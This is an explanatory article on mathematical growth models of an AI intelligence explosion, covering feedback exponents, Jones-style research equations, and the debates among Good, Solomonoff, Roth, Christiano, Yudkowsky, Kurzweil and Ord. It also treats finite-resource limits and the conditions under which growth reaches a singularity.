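# Growth models of the intelligence explosion: feedback, acceleration and finite resources

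## What does it mean for progress to speed up further progress?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems that help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. Growth models of this process treat AI's ability or efficiency as a quantity whose current level affects how fast it increases, like the size of an animal population. Depending on the model's assumptions, growth fades, holds steady or accelerates, and a finite limit eventually stops it.

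The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

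### The step that Good left out

Good's sentence describes many rounds of design as if they were one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) separates the rounds, with a first AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on. This chain leads to an explosion only if each machine is better than the one before and the improvements stay large enough or come quickly enough.

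David Chalmers restated Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010) and named its missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, the rest of the argument is mathematical induction. As *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) recounts the proof, a system that can produce a slightly more capable successor leads, after enough generations, to superintelligence. The argument depends almost entirely on the thesis, which can fail because the next improvement may be harder to find than the last.

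*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Toby Walsh, 2016) shows how much diminishing returns can limit self-improvement. Suppose each generation gains half as much as the previous one. To use made-up numbers, a machine at level 100 gains 50 points, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. It keeps improving forever but never reaches 200.

Some improvements in AI research can be made only once, after which a laboratory has to find others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and correcting a poor balance between model size and the amount of training data. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) makes the general point using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "recalcitrance", which means a system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom's simple model produces an explosion when recalcitrance stays constant or falls.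 The paper argues that there is no explosion if recalcitrance rises with intelligence, though it presents this as a reason to take recalcitrance seriously and not as a decisive refutation.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each improvement takes more effort, because more contributors can work in parallel and shared methods keep them from repeating each other's work. Writing, printing and digital networks all helped in this way. So whether an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as Good claimed, depends on whether research capacity grows faster than difficulty.

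The contest became a practical concern once AI companies began giving research work to their own systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. This share does not measure how fast research advances.

### Loops, rates and doublings

In a feedback loop, a process's output later becomes an input to the same process. Ord uses the example of a microphone squealing near a loudspeaker to show that such loops run in steps. If the microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps of about that length. A loop's generation time is the time one trip round it takes, which may be months or years for AI research.

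Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies are part of some feedback loop, and that AI has been in one for a long time. The strength of the loop therefore matters more than its existence, and measuring that strength requires a quantity to track. Growth models usually track the capability level, written *A*. In some models *A* is ability itself, and in others it is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when reaching a given level of performance takes half as much computing.

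These two readings of *A* are easy to confuse. Greater efficiency lets a laboratory run more AI workers on the same chips, but those workers need not be smarter. Ord therefore calls growth in this kind of *A* an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says that modelling an intelligence explosion is harder and still has to be done.

The growth rate of *A* is its increase per unit of time as a share of its present level, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026, better algorithms made it possible to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text with 1/700 of the training needed in 2019. That is about nine and a half doublings in seven years, or one roughly every nine months if the pace was even. This measure is narrow, and they say a fuller one would include what models can do with their training.

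Doubling time and generation time are different quantities. If one trip round the loop takes a time *T* and raises the level from *A*₀ to *A*₁, then

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{T}{\log_2(A_1/A_0)}.$$

In Ord's example, a loop that doubles the level every second and one that quadruples it every two seconds both have a doubling time of one second. The doubling time can therefore shrink because rounds get quicker, because each round brings a bigger gain, or both, and we can't tell which from the doubling time alone.

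An AI laboratory's feedback loop uses computing power, or compute, at several points. Researchers use training compute to produce the finished model, experimental compute to test which ideas work, and inference compute to run models after training, including any that are doing research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine what a model can do. In their account, the model then helps to find better algorithms, which also requires experimental and inference compute, and the better algorithms raise efficiency again.

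Self-sustaining acceleration is a stricter idea than feedback because it requires the growth rate to rise with the level reached while every outside input stays fixed. If a company's progress speeds up while it buys twice as many chips each year, the purchases may explain all of the acceleration. To test whether feedback alone can sustain the acceleration, a modeller holds the number of chips and human staff fixed and checks whether growth still speeds up.

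### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The loop in AI research is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but people mean different things by the term. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, found that people agree on only one element, that a model's capabilities feed back into the improvement of models. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use the term for any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic requires full autonomy, meaning an AI system that designs and develops its own successor, and adds that "we are not there yet".

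"Recursive self-improvement" has several meanings, and even one person may use it in more than one sense. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, records that Jack Clark, a co-author of Anthropic's piece, separated a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories' productivity compounds. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" cover very different ambitions, from a system that revises its own answers to one that conducts AI research.

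Ord's very broad definition includes cases where humans still do almost all the work, cases where an AI builds an entirely new system instead of altering itself, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. *From Grind to Grasp* uses a much stricter one. A system must help to build a successor for which the next step of similar size takes less effort, or for which the same resources produce a bigger step. This must continue across a sequence of systems, so one impressive round is not enough.

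*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes assistance from autonomy. It explains that the feedback loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, and need not be the commonly imagined single program rewriting its own code. It adds that a growing AI share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

Much of the confusion comes from treating who does the research and whether it accelerates as the same question. Progress could slow even after AI took over every research task, because the remaining discoveries had become too hard. Partial automation could, in principle, make progress accelerate while people still did some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore dropped recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a technical term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration instead.

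"Intelligence explosion" is also used in different senses. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, whereas *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* requires a sustained rise in the growth rate and mentions infinity as another reasonable definition. The looser usage, a rapid and self-driven acceleration, better fits what researchers expect. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes the modelled quantity will become infinite.

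### Four patterns of growth

Growth patterns are easier to tell apart by their successive doubling times than by their curves. The table below gives toy calculations in which the first doubling always takes two years.

| Pattern | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: the same amount added each year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years | 32 years |
| Exponential: the same percentage added each year | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
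| Super-exponential: each doubling takes half as long as the last | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 6½ weeks |
| S-shaped (logistic), with a ceiling at 20 times the start | 2 years | 2.2 years | 2.6 years | 4.8 years | never |

Linear growth never stops, but its percentage rate keeps falling. That rate stays constant in exponential growth and keeps rising in super-exponential growth. The super-exponential version in the table comes from a thought experiment that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and Ord retells. In it, AIs take over the research that makes computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. When speeds double, the AIs work twice as fast and need half the time for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the model's computing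 speed is infinite, so the model must fail before then. Ord lists some reasons: chip progress has needed ever more labour and capital, new generations of chips take time to manufacture, and physics sets final limits.

Growth in the S-shaped row looks almost exponential at first. The first two doubling times differ by only about two months, and the ceiling noticeably slows growth only late in the process.

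Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it, so calling AI progress "exponential" means little without saying what was measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and Ord points out that the same programs have improved exponentially on that underlying measure.

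### Three things a finite resource can limit

Chips, electricity, data and time are all finite, but they don't all limit growth in the same way. Ord distinguishes between a minimum length for each round, a maximum speed at which the level can grow, and a maximum for the level itself.

Rounds of improvement vary widely in length. Developing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, while finding a better way to train models takes months. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds, but Ord expects such quick loops to stop yielding gains soon because they change only a small part of what makes a system good at research. At some point rounds stop getting shorter, and growth then depends on the gain per round. Growth becomes linear if each round adds a fixed amount and exponential if each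 adds a fixed percentage. If the percentage itself keeps rising, growth stays super-exponential, though the level remains finite at every date, so a minimum round length does not by itself cap the growth rate.

A cap on growth is a separate constraint from a floor on the length of rounds. Suppose that progress depends entirely on new chips and that factories can deliver only so many a year. *A* may then rise without end, but at best in a straight line, because each year's gain is limited. A cap on the percentage rate would instead limit *A* to exponential growth. If each round brings the same percentage gain, a floor on the length of rounds produces this kind of cap. Ord thinks the floor is a particularly likely source of such a cap, which is why the two are easily confused.

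The ceiling, usually written *K*, limits how high *A* can go but doesn't determine how fast *A* approaches it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, which better code can at most double. Growth slows as *A* nears the ceiling, an effect modellers call saturation.

In another toy calculation, which combines the three, every round raises *A* by 10%. With one round a year, *A* grows by 10% a year. If AI assistance gradually shortens the rounds to a month, the growth rate rises throughout the transition, so growth is super-exponential. If a month is the shortest possible round, the growth rate then stops rising, and *A* multiplies by about 3.1 every year. A ceiling at ten times the level at which monthly rounds began would allow about two years of growth at that pace, and a ceiling at a thousand times that level would allow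 about six, though saturation would slow growth near the ceiling in both cases.

More of one resource may relieve one constraint and leave another in place. A laboratory that doubles its chips may finish each round of improvement sooner, but if a lack of suitable data limits how far it can progress, it may still reach the same limit. Better data could raise that limit without making the rounds faster.

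## When does a feedback loop fade, grow steadily or explode?

Most growth models of AI progress start from one equation, in which the speed of improvement depends on a power of the level already reached:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the capability level *A* rises. The constant *k* scales that rate, and the feedback exponent *p* describes how strongly the rate depends on the present level. Doubling *A* doubles the rate when *p* = 1, quadruples it when *p* = 2 and leaves it unchanged when *p* = 0. (Ord calls the exponent *r*, a letter that other papers use for a different quantity.) The mathematics is the same whether *A* stands for ability or for algorithmic efficiency.

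Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *kA*^(*p*−1). If *p* is below 1, this rate falls as *A* rises. If *p* is 1, it stays at *k*. If *p* is above 1, it rises with *A*, and the acceleration is self-sustaining as long as *k* contains only fixed inputs.

### Solving the equation

Collecting the *A* terms on one side and integrating gives, for any *p* other than 1,

$$A(t) = \left[A_0^{1-p} + (1-p)kt\right]^{1/(1-p)},$$

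where *A*₀ is the level at the start. For *p* = 1 the solution is the familiar exponential, *A*₀e^(*kt*).

With *p* below 1, the bracket grows steadily and *A* grows as a power of time. With *p* above 1, the bracket shrinks instead, and because the outer exponent is now negative, *A* rises as the bracket shrinks. When the bracket reaches zero, *A* is infinite. This finite-time singularity comes at

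$$t^* = \frac{A_0^{1-p}}{k(p-1)}.$$

The time needed to go from *A* to 2*A* is proportional to *A*^(1−*p*), so each doubling takes 2^(1−*p*) times as long as the one before. When *p* is above 1, that factor is less than 1, and the doubling times form a shrinking geometric series with a finite sum. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period, so *A* becomes infinite at a definite date.

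The table gives a toy calculation with *A*₀ = 1 and *k* = 1 per year, so every case starts at the same speed.

| *p* | Solution | Level after 1 year | Level after 10 years | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + *t* | 2 | 11 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 2.25 | 36 | 1.41 times |
| 1 | e^*t* | 2.72 | about 22,000 | the same |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − *t*/2)² | 4 | none: infinite at 2 years | 0.71 times |

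With *p* = 0.5, the first doubling takes ten months and the tenth takes almost nineteen years. The percentage growth rate falls, but *A* still gains more each year than the year before. The yearly gains shrink only if *p* is negative. With *p* = 1.5, nearly all of the rise comes at the very end. *A* reaches 4 after one year, 16 after eighteen months and 400 about five weeks before the singularity.

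The constant *k* affects the timing of growth but not its type. Doubling *k* halves the wait for a singularity when *p* is above 1, but no value of *k* can produce one when *p* is 1 or less.

Exponents close to 1 are hard to tell apart in practice. In the same toy setting with *p* = 1.1, the singularity is ten years away, but *A* has to grow about a thousandfold before its doubling time halves. If a ceiling limited *A* to a few hundred times its starting value, growth would accelerate only mildly, and the predicted singularity would hardly matter.

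### An exponent for AI research

The equation leaves *p* open. To find its value for AI research, modellers need an account of how effort turns into discoveries, and many of them borrow one from the economist Charles Jones. Many earlier economic models implied that growth depends on the scale of research, so that more researchers mean a permanently higher growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised economies contradict this prediction, and modified the theory to fit. In Ord's notation, the central equation is

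$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta},$$

where *A* is the stock of ideas or the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their basic productivity.

The exponent *λ* accounts for duplicated effort. If two teams run the same experiment, the second adds little. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress at *λ* = 1, but raises it by only 41% at *λ* = 0.5. Economists usually expect *λ* to be 1 or less.

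The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as *A* grows. If *β* were zero, a team of constant size could add the same percentage to *A* every year. When *β* is positive, each doubling of *A* cuts the team's percentage growth by a factor of 2^*β*. If *β* is below 1, earlier discoveries still increase the absolute amount the team adds each year. That amount stays constant when *β* is 1 and shrinks when *β* is above 1.

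The number of transistors on a computer chip, for example, doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, according to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021). By the end of that period, each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.2. For the United States economy as a whole, Jones estimates a *β* of about 3 if *λ* is 1.

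With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is always below 1, so growth fades. In Jones's theory, steady growth requires a growing research workforce, and *A* then grows at *λ*/*β* times the workforce's growth rate. The ratio *λ*/*β* is the returns to research, *r*. It is the number of times *A* doubles for each doubling of research effort, whether current or cumulative, since both grow at the same rate when growth is steady. With *λ* = 1, Jones's figures imply an *r* of about 5 for chips and about a third for the US economy.

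AI changes the calculation because the research workforce can itself be a product of research. Let *A* now stand for algorithmic efficiency, and let *C* be the computing power on which AI researchers run. Chips that can run 1,000 AI researchers today can run 2,000 after efficiency doubles, so the labour supply is *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

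If computing power stays fixed, *δC*^*λ* is a constant and plays the part of *k*. The feedback exponent is therefore

$$p = 1 + \lambda - \beta.$$

It exceeds 1 exactly when *λ* is larger than *β*, or equivalently when *r* = *λ*/*β* is larger than 1. When efficiency doubles, so does the AI workforce, which eventually brings *r* further doublings of efficiency. Each round of improvement is therefore smaller than the last if *r* is 0.7, and larger if *r* is above 1.

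So *r* determines whether the model explodes, but not how sharply. Since *p* − 1 equals *β*(*r* − 1), two research fields with the same *r* can accelerate at different rates. For example, the made-up values *λ* = 1 with *β* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.4 with *β* = 0.2 both give *r* = 2. In the first case, *p* is 1.5 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. In the second, *p* is 1.2 and each doubling takes 87% as long as the last.

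Ord attributes this recent use of Jones's equation to Davidson and colleagues, who consider AI systems that can do research as well as people. The simple version has no human workers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a practical reason to hold *C* fixed. Software improvements can raise performance on existing hardware, without waiting for new chips. The derivation also counts computing power only as what AI workers run on, and leaves out the experiments that need it too.

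### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ord points out that Solomonoff modelled AI labour feeding into the technology behind AI decades before the current papers. In the series Ord retells, successive doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, for a total of four years. This is the power law with *p* = 2, because each doubling takes 2^(1−2), or half, as long as the last. Setting *A*₀ = 1 and *k* = ¼ per year reproduces the series, and the formula for *t*\* also gives four years.

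The original essay has a slightly more complicated calculation. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, tracked the size *c* of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. His second variable, *x*, was the computing power that a dollar buys. Steady spending *s* adds machines at the rate *sx*, and the growth rate of *x* is proportional to *c*:

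$$\frac{dc}{dt} = sx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = ac.$$

Solomonoff chose *a* so that a community of size 1 would double computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the equations gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{a(c^2-1)}{2} + s,$$

and once *c* is large, the squared term dominates and the community follows the power law with *p* = 2.

At *s* = 1, a year's spending at the initial price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff put the singularity 4.62 years away at that level of spending, 11.11 years away with a tenth of it and 21.51 years away with a hundredth. (Integrating the equation exactly makes each date about a tenth of a year earlier.) Cutting the spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback loop.

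Solomonoff did not expect the research community to become infinite, but he thought a hundredfold increase was very likely within about eleven years once the process had begun. He thought his most vulnerable assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had depended on a succession of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

In Jones's terms, Solomonoff set *λ* to 1 and *β* to zero, so that ideas never get harder to find. Setting *β* to 0.2, Jones's estimate for chips, would lower *p* only from 2 to 1.8. Solomonoff suspected that *λ* might be above 1 for machines. In an afterthought to the essay, he argued that the parts of one large machine could share their thoughts far more fully than human scientists can, so multiplying its capacity by some factor would multiply its scientific output by a much larger factor.

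### Diminishing returns and the missing machines

The computer scientist Aaron Roth used a toy model to argue that even mild diminishing returns prevent an explosion. In the model, a system's intelligence depends on all the research done so far, and the system does new research at a speed equal to its intelligence. If intelligence equals accumulated research, it grows exponentially, and after 1,000 steps it is a number with more than 300 digits. If intelligence is only the logarithm of accumulated research, it is still below 17 after a million steps.

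Roth was more interested in the cases in between. If *I* = *R*^*a*, then *R* follows the power law with *p* = *a*. When *a* = ½, intelligence grows linearly. When *a* = ⅔, the gains increase over time, but growth is still only polynomial, as it is for every *a* below 1. Roth concluded that growth is exponential only if designing intelligence is one of the rare tasks with no diminishing returns at all, which he thought unlikely. He acknowledged in a postscript that an exponent above 1 would produce a singularity.

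In the AI version of Jones's equation with *λ* = 1, efficiency eventually grows as cumulative research to the power 1/*β*, which is *r*, so Roth's exponent *a* is the same quantity as *r*, the returns to research. When Roth limits *a* to values below 1, he assumes the answer to the main question, which is whether *r* is above 1. "Diminishing returns" can mean that *r* is below 1, or only that each further doubling takes more effort than the last. Chip research had diminishing returns in the second sense, yet its *r* was about 5. Diminishing returns of that kind don't rule out an explosion in this model as long as *r* stays above 1.

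Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Roth that semiconductor output had grown much faster than investment in semiconductor research, so the exponent for chips appeared to be above 1 on Roth's own model. Christiano also disagreed that proportional returns are an extreme case. He argued that it is nearly as natural for a fixed amount of effort to double efficiency as to add a fixed amount to it, so only data can settle the question. Roth agreed that his linear case becomes more plausible if breakthroughs multiply performance.

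Christiano's main objection was that Roth's model leaves out investment in capital. In the model, a smarter system thinks faster or better but never builds more computers. Economists usually treat output as the product of physical capital and technology, and an economy can invest in both. Christiano noted that such a model grows exponentially even if technology doesn't improve, because machines help to make more machines. Any steady improvement in technology, even one with sharply diminishing returns, then leads to a singularity.

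Suppose half of all output goes into machines and half into research, and technology improves only as the square root of accumulated research, *R*. Machines and research then accumulate at the same rate, so output is proportional to *R* × *R*^½ and *p* is 1.5, compared with 0.5 in Roth's model with the same square root.

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes an economic model that behaves similarly. The model has a fixed population and reaches a singularity if the exponents on capital and existing technology in its research equation add up to more than 1, even if neither exceeds 1 alone.

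Christiano conceded that a loop that involves building machines might take years to explode, while a purely mental one might take weeks. Which model fits therefore depends on the time period. Over a few months, an AI company's stock of chips is roughly fixed, as in Roth's model, and the outcome depends on *r*. Over a decade, the company can buy or build many more chips, as long as energy, materials and money do not run out.

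### Returns on reinvested thinking

Roth and Christiano disagreed about a question that Yudkowsky (2013) had called "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An AI can put its mental work into getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which increase the mental work it can do next. Yudkowsky asked how large the return on each investment would be, and whether it could last.

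He sketched three outcomes: a fizzle if each unit of improvement causes less than one further unit, a steady combustion if it causes slightly more than one, and an explosion if it causes far more. In the fizzle, an AI that invests work *w* in itself gets back only log(*w*), because for most interesting tasks each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing. Reinvesting the gain barely helps. In a toy calculation with natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work return 6.908. Adding those to the original 1,000 raises the return to 6.915, and repeating the process leaves it unchanged to three decimal places.

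The case for steady growth, or combustion, is that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while people reinvested what they learned, and machines doing the same might also improve exponentially, but faster. The case for an explosion starts from human evolution. Yudkowsky argued that large gains in our ancestors' mental abilities did not take exponentially more evolutionary time. He also argued that an AI could reinvest its discoveries in bigger or faster brains, which people have never been able to do.

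These arguments rely on very different kinds of evidence, and Yudkowsky did not claim to have measured the return. He warned that the three outcomes are points on a spectrum that reduces several variables to one. He proposed that each side write down its return curve and state which historical observations would count against it. Estimating *r* is a narrow version of this proposal, since it covers gains in efficiency but leaves out whatever an AI gains by becoming smarter.

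Yudkowsky was partly responding to Sandberg's survey, which lists nine meanings of "technological singularity". They range from a point beyond which nobody can predict events to literally infinite progress, which few people, if any, consider plausible. Sandberg reviews models of population, knowledge, cities and economies. He found that explosive growth is easy to produce mathematically, because even small increasing returns are enough. He also found a "notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky quoted as a reason for his own paper.

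Sandberg's survey also describes an attempt to settle the exponent by logic alone. Some economists required that knowledge neither start from zero nor become infinite at a finite date. Only *p* = 1 meets both conditions, because *A* becomes infinite at a finite date if the exponent is above 1, and running the equation backwards brings *A* down to zero if it is below 1. In the toy calculation above, *A* is infinite two years after the start when *p* = 1.5 and zero two years before the start when *p* = 0.5. Sandberg objected that a simplified model of a complicated process doesn't have to hold for all time. A model with a singularity can describe present growth well and stop applying before the singularity, and he thought that its fit to past and present growth was the better test.

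### What a power law takes for granted

A single exponent *p* implies that the feedback works the same way at every level. Raising *A* from 1 to 2 changes the next doubling time by the same factor as raising it from 1,000 to 2,000. Nobody has shown that research behaves like this, and the periodical The Market for Ideas notes that there is no reason why research productivity should vary smoothly with the stock of ideas, or even always in the same direction. The equation also has no natural stopping point. Ord observes that diminishing returns in these models can slow the growth of *A* but never halt it, because the models use a power law. Other equations easily produce a ceiling.

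The equation also leaves out any delay between a change in the level and its effect on progress. Real feedback takes time, and adding a generation time to the model makes singularities much harder to reach. Even without delays, some equations outside the power-law family produce growth that accelerates forever but never becomes infinite.

The value of *p* also depends on how one measures *A*. If *A* grows with *p* = 1.5, its square grows with *p* = 1.25 and its square root with *p* = 2, but all three reach the singularity on the same date. Even taking the logarithm of *A* doesn't remove a singularity, because the logarithm becomes infinite when *A* does.

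A singularity in *A* may mean only that a system has mastered one kind of task. Ord gives the example of a system's average time between failures, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes. On a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, the same system would score 100%.

The assumption of a constant exponent matters most for long-range predictions. Suppose *p* starts at 1.5, as in the table, but *β* jumps from 0.5 to 2 once *A* reaches 100, because the easier kinds of improvement have run out. With *λ* = 1, *p* then drops to zero. *A* follows the hyperbolic curve until it reaches 100 at 1.8 years, then rises in a straight line. At two years, when it would have become infinite under the original equation, it is 300.

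## Can growth keep accelerating without heading for infinity?

In the power-law model, growth that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity at some date. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that in other models growth can accelerate forever and still be finite at every date, and argues that feedback in AI research is more likely to behave this way. It first replaces the power law with a general equation, then replaces continuous growth with separate rounds of improvement.

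### Adding up the time to infinity

Suppose the speed of improvement is any function *f* of the level already reached:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A).$$

At level *A*, a small gain *dA* takes a time *dA*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{f(A)}\,dA.$$

If the total is finite, *A* becomes infinite at that time; otherwise it never does. Ord calls a finite total the blow-up condition. Blow-up also requires *f* to stay above zero as *A* rises, because growth stops at any level where *f* is zero.

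If *f*(*A*) = *A*² and *A* starts at 1, the integral to infinity is exactly 1, so the singularity comes after one unit of time. If *f*(*A*) = *A*, the integral up to a given level is the logarithm of that level minus a constant, so it grows without limit as the level rises. Exponential growth therefore does not reach infinity in finite time.

Accelerating is easier than blowing up. The percentage growth rate is *f*(*A*)/*A*, and *A* eventually outgrows every exponential if that ratio rises without limit. Ord's main example is *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, using natural logarithms. Its growth rate is log *A*, which keeps rising but does so slowly. Writing *u* for log *A* turns the equation into *du*/*dt* = *u*, so the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially, and

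$$A(t) = A_0^{\,e^t}$$

for any starting level above 1. This is doubly exponential growth. It is extremely fast, but *A* is finite at every date.

The doubling times show why it never reaches infinity in a finite time. Starting from *A* = 2, the first doubling takes 0.69 units of time, the tenth 0.095 and the hundredth about 0.01. The *n*th doubling takes close to 1/*n*. These times shrink towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, because the third and fourth terms add up to more than a half, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. In a power law with *p* above 1, by contrast, each doubling time is a fixed fraction of the one before, so the sum is finite.

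*A* log *A* behaves, near any given level of *A*, like a power law with a feedback exponent of 1 + 1/log *A*, which is about 1.22 when *A* is 100 and 1.07 when *A* is a million. The exponent is always above 1, but it falls towards 1 quickly enough to prevent a singularity.

A rising growth rate is not enough to predict that a measure will reach infinity in a finite time. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as *e*^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months. It would be about 1,300 times its starting value after a year and 3 trillion times after two, but it would still be finite at every later date.

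### Kurzweil and Moravec on the borderline

Two writers on AI explored this borderline long before Ord. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) assumed that each unit added to the world's knowledge, *W*, multiplies computer speed, *V*, by a fixed factor, so that *V* = *e*^*W*. If people add to *W* at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the work instead, and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, then *dW*/*dt* = *e*^*W*. Starting from *W* = 0, the solution is *V* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1.

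Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) looked for the weakest feedback that still produces a singularity. Lowering the exponent of a power law towards 1 only postpones the singularity. Replacing the extra power with a logarithm removes it, but squaring the logarithm restores it. The table gives values for Moravec's two solutions, which start at the same level and speed.

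| Time | *dx*/*dt* = *x*(1 + log *x*) | *dx*/*dt* = *x*(1 + log *x*)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 8,100 |
| 1 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 2 | about 600 | none |
| 5 | about 10⁶⁴ | none |

Growth can get even closer to the borderline without a singularity. Multiplying *A* log *A* by log(log *A*) gives triple exponential growth, and multiplying by a further nested logarithm gives quadruple exponential growth. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity.

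The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the version without a singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to a book on the technological singularity, he modeled knowledge, *W*, as growing at the rate *W* + *W* log *W*. The second term represents a network effect. If a network of *n* people is worth log *n* to each of them, it is worth *n* log *n* in total. Kurzweil found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter and energy", and thought the history of computing matched a double exponential.

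But finite matter and energy are a weak reason for choosing this equation, because a doubly exponential quantity also quickly exceeds any finite limit, as the last row of the table shows. The history of computing doesn't show that the equation is right either. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* also derives a double exponential from a different assumption, that spending on computing grows exponentially for outside reasons. That kind of acceleration isn't self-sustaining, because it ends when the spending stops growing.

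Ord worked out the same form before learning of Kurzweil's proposal, and justifies it in a similar way. Let *A* be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that each one's contribution is proportional to log *A*, because researchers benefit slightly from each other's work. Progress is then proportional to *A* log *A*. But duplicated effort or ideas that get harder to find could easily upset this balance. In a toy calculation, multiplying *A* log *A* by *A*^(−0.1) makes growth accelerate until *A* is about 22,000 and slow down after that. If continuous equations described growth completely, endless acceleration without a singularity would be a rare special case.

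### What happens when improvement comes in rounds

Differential equations assume that every gain starts contributing to further gains immediately. AI research works in steps, since someone has to build a better system before it can help with the next one. Ord therefore writes the level after each round as

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n).$$

If every round takes the same time, no choice of *f* can produce a singularity. Only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the level on that date is finite. The same is true if rounds vary in length but never become shorter than some minimum.

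In a toy calculation with *f*(*A*) = *A*² per year and *A* starting at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after exactly one year. With monthly rounds, each adding a twelfth of *A*², the level is only 6.9 after a year, but it reaches 5.9 million after eighteen months and about 7 × 10²³ after twenty. With yearly rounds, it is 2 after the first year and 1,806 after the fourth.

Ord obtains the same result without separate rounds, for a smooth process in which the speed of growth depends on the level a fixed time *T* earlier. Over any stretch of length *T*, the levels reached before the stretch began determine how fast *A* grows. Those levels are finite, so *A* is still finite when the stretch ends, and the same reasoning applies to the next stretch.

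So a singularity is possible only if the rounds themselves become shorter and shorter. Ord states the exact requirement as a theorem. Let *Tₙ* be the length of the *n*th round and Δ*Aₙ* the gain it brings. Then *A* has a singularity if and only if

$$\sum T_n \text{ is finite} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum \Delta A_n = \infty.$$

The first requirement is the Zeno condition, named after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The second is the boundlessness condition.

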